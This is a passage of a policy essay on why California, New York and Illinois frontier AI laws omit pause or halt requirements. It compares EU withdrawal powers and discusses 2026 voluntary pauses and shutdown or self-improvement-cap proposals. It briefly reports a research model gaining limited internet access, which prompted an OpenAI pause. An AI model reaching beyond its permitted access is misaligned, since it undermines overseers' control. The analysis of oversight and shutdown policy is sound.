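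The objection about evidence better explains why the rules on halting disappeared. To decide whether a risk is "unreasonable", a court would need estimates that experts dispute, and a mistaken ban could keep a useful model off the market. The objection about size does not explain the change, since SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

The experts Newsom then appointed did not recommend against such bans, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave policymakers a framework but did "not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. The article adds that the experts thought evidence of weapons risks had grown since their March draft. Legislators took up the report's advice on transparency, and the committee described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that was narrower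 than SB 1047. Choosing a narrower bill was a political decision that the report allowed but did not require.

Uncertain evidence also does not explain why SB 53 does not require developers to describe when they would pause. A state needs no scientific knowledge to require a developer to publish the conditions under which it would stop training, or to say that it has none. Such a rule would have fitted the rest of the act, which sets no thresholds itself but requires developers to explain how they approach them. It would also have turned a common voluntary practice into a legal requirement, which is what legislators said they were doing.

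In July 2025, the committee proposed a related rule that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. It noted that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The final act does not include that requirement, so a Californian reading a framework today may not be able to tell whether the company can shut down its model, or when it would do so.

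When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she gave a different reason for following California, saying that the act built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. Consistency is useful to companies that operate in both states, but it also meant that New York repeated California's omission of a commitment to pause or halt development. Illinois then copied the same list of subjects.

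### The reasons commentators infer

Industry opposition probably mattered a lot. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled that advocates had asked for transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible. The record partly supports this explanation. Legislators were willing to vote for a ban, so the opposition must have worked mainly through the governors. But neither governor said that companies had persuaded him or her, and business groups continued to resist the weaker bill, SB 53. In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended.

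Competition gives one company a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a weaker reason to leave a pause out of a law, because a law can make all the companies it covers stop under the same conditions. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise is therefore an argument for legislation. However, a state law may not reach a developer in China, and American legislators may fear giving that developer time to catch up. This is a serious objection to a long pause by American companies, but a much weaker one to a rule that keeps one dangerous model off the market until its developer fixes it.

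Fear that the federal government would override state laws is unlikely to explain California's choice, though some observers suspect it led states to avoid strong rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and he signed SB 53 before the order as well. Congress had considered blocking state laws earlier in 2025, but SB 53's basic design came from the veto and the expert report. The federal threat could have influenced New York's amendments and Illinois's act, which came later.

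### Would a pause promise be enforceable?

A developer can still write a pause commitment into its mandated framework. If it does, it is legally required to keep that commitment, because it has a duty to follow the framework. For example, a developer might promise to stop training any model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided until its safety committee approves new containment measures. If it kept training such a model without that approval, it would break the law, even if no harm resulted.

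The fine would not be enough to make the company stop. Leaving a cluster of 25,000 H100 chips idle, at $2 per chip-hour, costs $1.2 million a day, which is more than California's maximum penalty for one violation. Leaving it idle for six weeks would cost about $50 million in chips alone. A court order would be a much stronger remedy, though the Attorney General would probably have to seek it under the Unfair Competition Law. The company could also amend its framework to remove the promise before it had to act on it.

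Lawyers have good reason to advise a company against promising to pause or halt development, as with any precise promise, because the company risks an investigation if it misjudges the condition for stopping but breaks no rule by omitting the promise. A law that required every developer to state its conditions would remove some of this disadvantage, because no developer could legally omit them.

Anthropic ended its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, is a more convincing explanation than the act. Anthropic already had a separate compliance document for California, so it could probably have kept the promise in its voluntary policy without making it enforceable.

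### Who can order a halt elsewhere?

Unlike the US statutes, the EU Code allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must take whatever measures are necessary before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict access, keep the model off the market, or withdraw a model it has already released. It must then reassess the risks.

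Like Anthropic's old promise, the rule covers training as well as release, and it also leaves the first judgement to the company. It could even have an effect in California. If a company uses one public document for both places, as OpenAI does, and commits in it to proceed only when risks are acceptable, California's Attorney General can hold the company to that commitment too.

The AI Act adds a power that does not depend on the company's judgement. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

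Article 93 refers to a model's availability on the market and does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run. For a model still in training, the EU therefore relies mostly on the commitment in the Code.

The US government has shown that it can stop a model without a safety statute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, even though an executive order that same month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

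That 19-day withdrawal was a more forceful intervention than anything SB 53 allows. It also shows the disadvantage of relying on general powers to halt a model. Export law exists to control who gets a technology. It does not specify in advance which test result will lead to an order or what a developer must fix to make the model available again, though a safety statute could have specified both.

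### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work in the second half of 2026, though no safety framework law required it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). That month, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

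OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A partial pause of two weeks seems to fall short of that. OpenAI might answer that it specified the safeguards quickly, so a longer halt was unnecessary. Because the commitment was voluntary, it is unclear whether any regulator had the authority to check that claim.

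OpenAI's next pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This system is similar to the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required two years earlier.

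*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

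Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters who model AI progress were less impressed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay future capabilities.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
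| A 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, kept up throughout a period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the training delay is so low because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period slows the research itself, because each new model starts helping to build the next one later. Lifland says the figures for the longest wait are very uncertain, and he thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. The estimates also measure only lost speed. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security, and all six weeks count toward that, however little they change the date of a future model.

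The delay also counts against Anthropic's argument in February that it could not promise to pause alone. Nine months later it did delay alone, and evidently thought the consequences were acceptable. The old promise was much more demanding, because it had no end date and could have stopped all work on a model. Still, Anthropic could probably have kept a narrower commitment, such as a promise to delay training until the security of its model weights met a stated standard.

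### From voluntary pauses to legal ones

Amodei (2026) called for a general slowdown in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investment in safety was no longer sufficient and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It includes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, which would extend what the states already do. Two of its other proposals would supply the requirement to pause or halt development that the statutes lack.

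One proposal would let the government block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. The other proposal would stop companies from using a significantly stronger model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

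Amodei still describes stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose large benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is weaker than the 2023 promise, which applied if a particular model lacked the necessary safeguards, even if the company's overall outlook had not changed.

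Lifland supports a government power to block models but thinks the outline is too cautious. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. He also prefers limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because risk assessment is so immature that decisions about individual models would be disputed. This is a real weakness, because an agency asked to block a training run would have to predict what a model could do before it exists, whereas it could measure computing power. But a limit on computing power would slow safe research as well as dangerous research.

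California has moved in the same direction. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the "kill switch" in Newsom's September order to state agencies came from the bill he had vetoed, and attributes his change of position to growing public alarm. The order only asked experts to consider a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

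In recommendations released on 18 November, the Governor of California proposed that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

A developer with a pause commitment should stop before a model becomes dangerous, while officials would order an emergency shutdown once they knew that something was going wrong. During the Hugging Face attack, no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop in time, because nobody had told the state. The shutdown proposal therefore depends on another recommendation, to expand incident reporting. It would also do little about stolen or publicly downloaded copies, a limit that SB 1047 shared.

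The cap on self-improvement is closer to a compulsory pause, but somebody has to decide what it covers. Amodei and his critics agree that AI already does a lot of routine work on AI development, so a literal ban on using models to improve models would prohibit ordinary programming. A cap that applied only when no human was involved would be easy to avoid by having an engineer approve each step without reading it. Supporters also describe the proposal differently. The governor's office calls it a power to set a cap, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised it as including a ban.

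None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, saying companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Some safety groups want Newsom to act before then by calling a special session of the legislature or using his existing powers.

Congress could still prevent states from adding a halting rule. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules. If Congress copied the current texts, federal law would have no halting rule, and California could not add one. Amodei instead argues that a federal law should primarily set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026)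 quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
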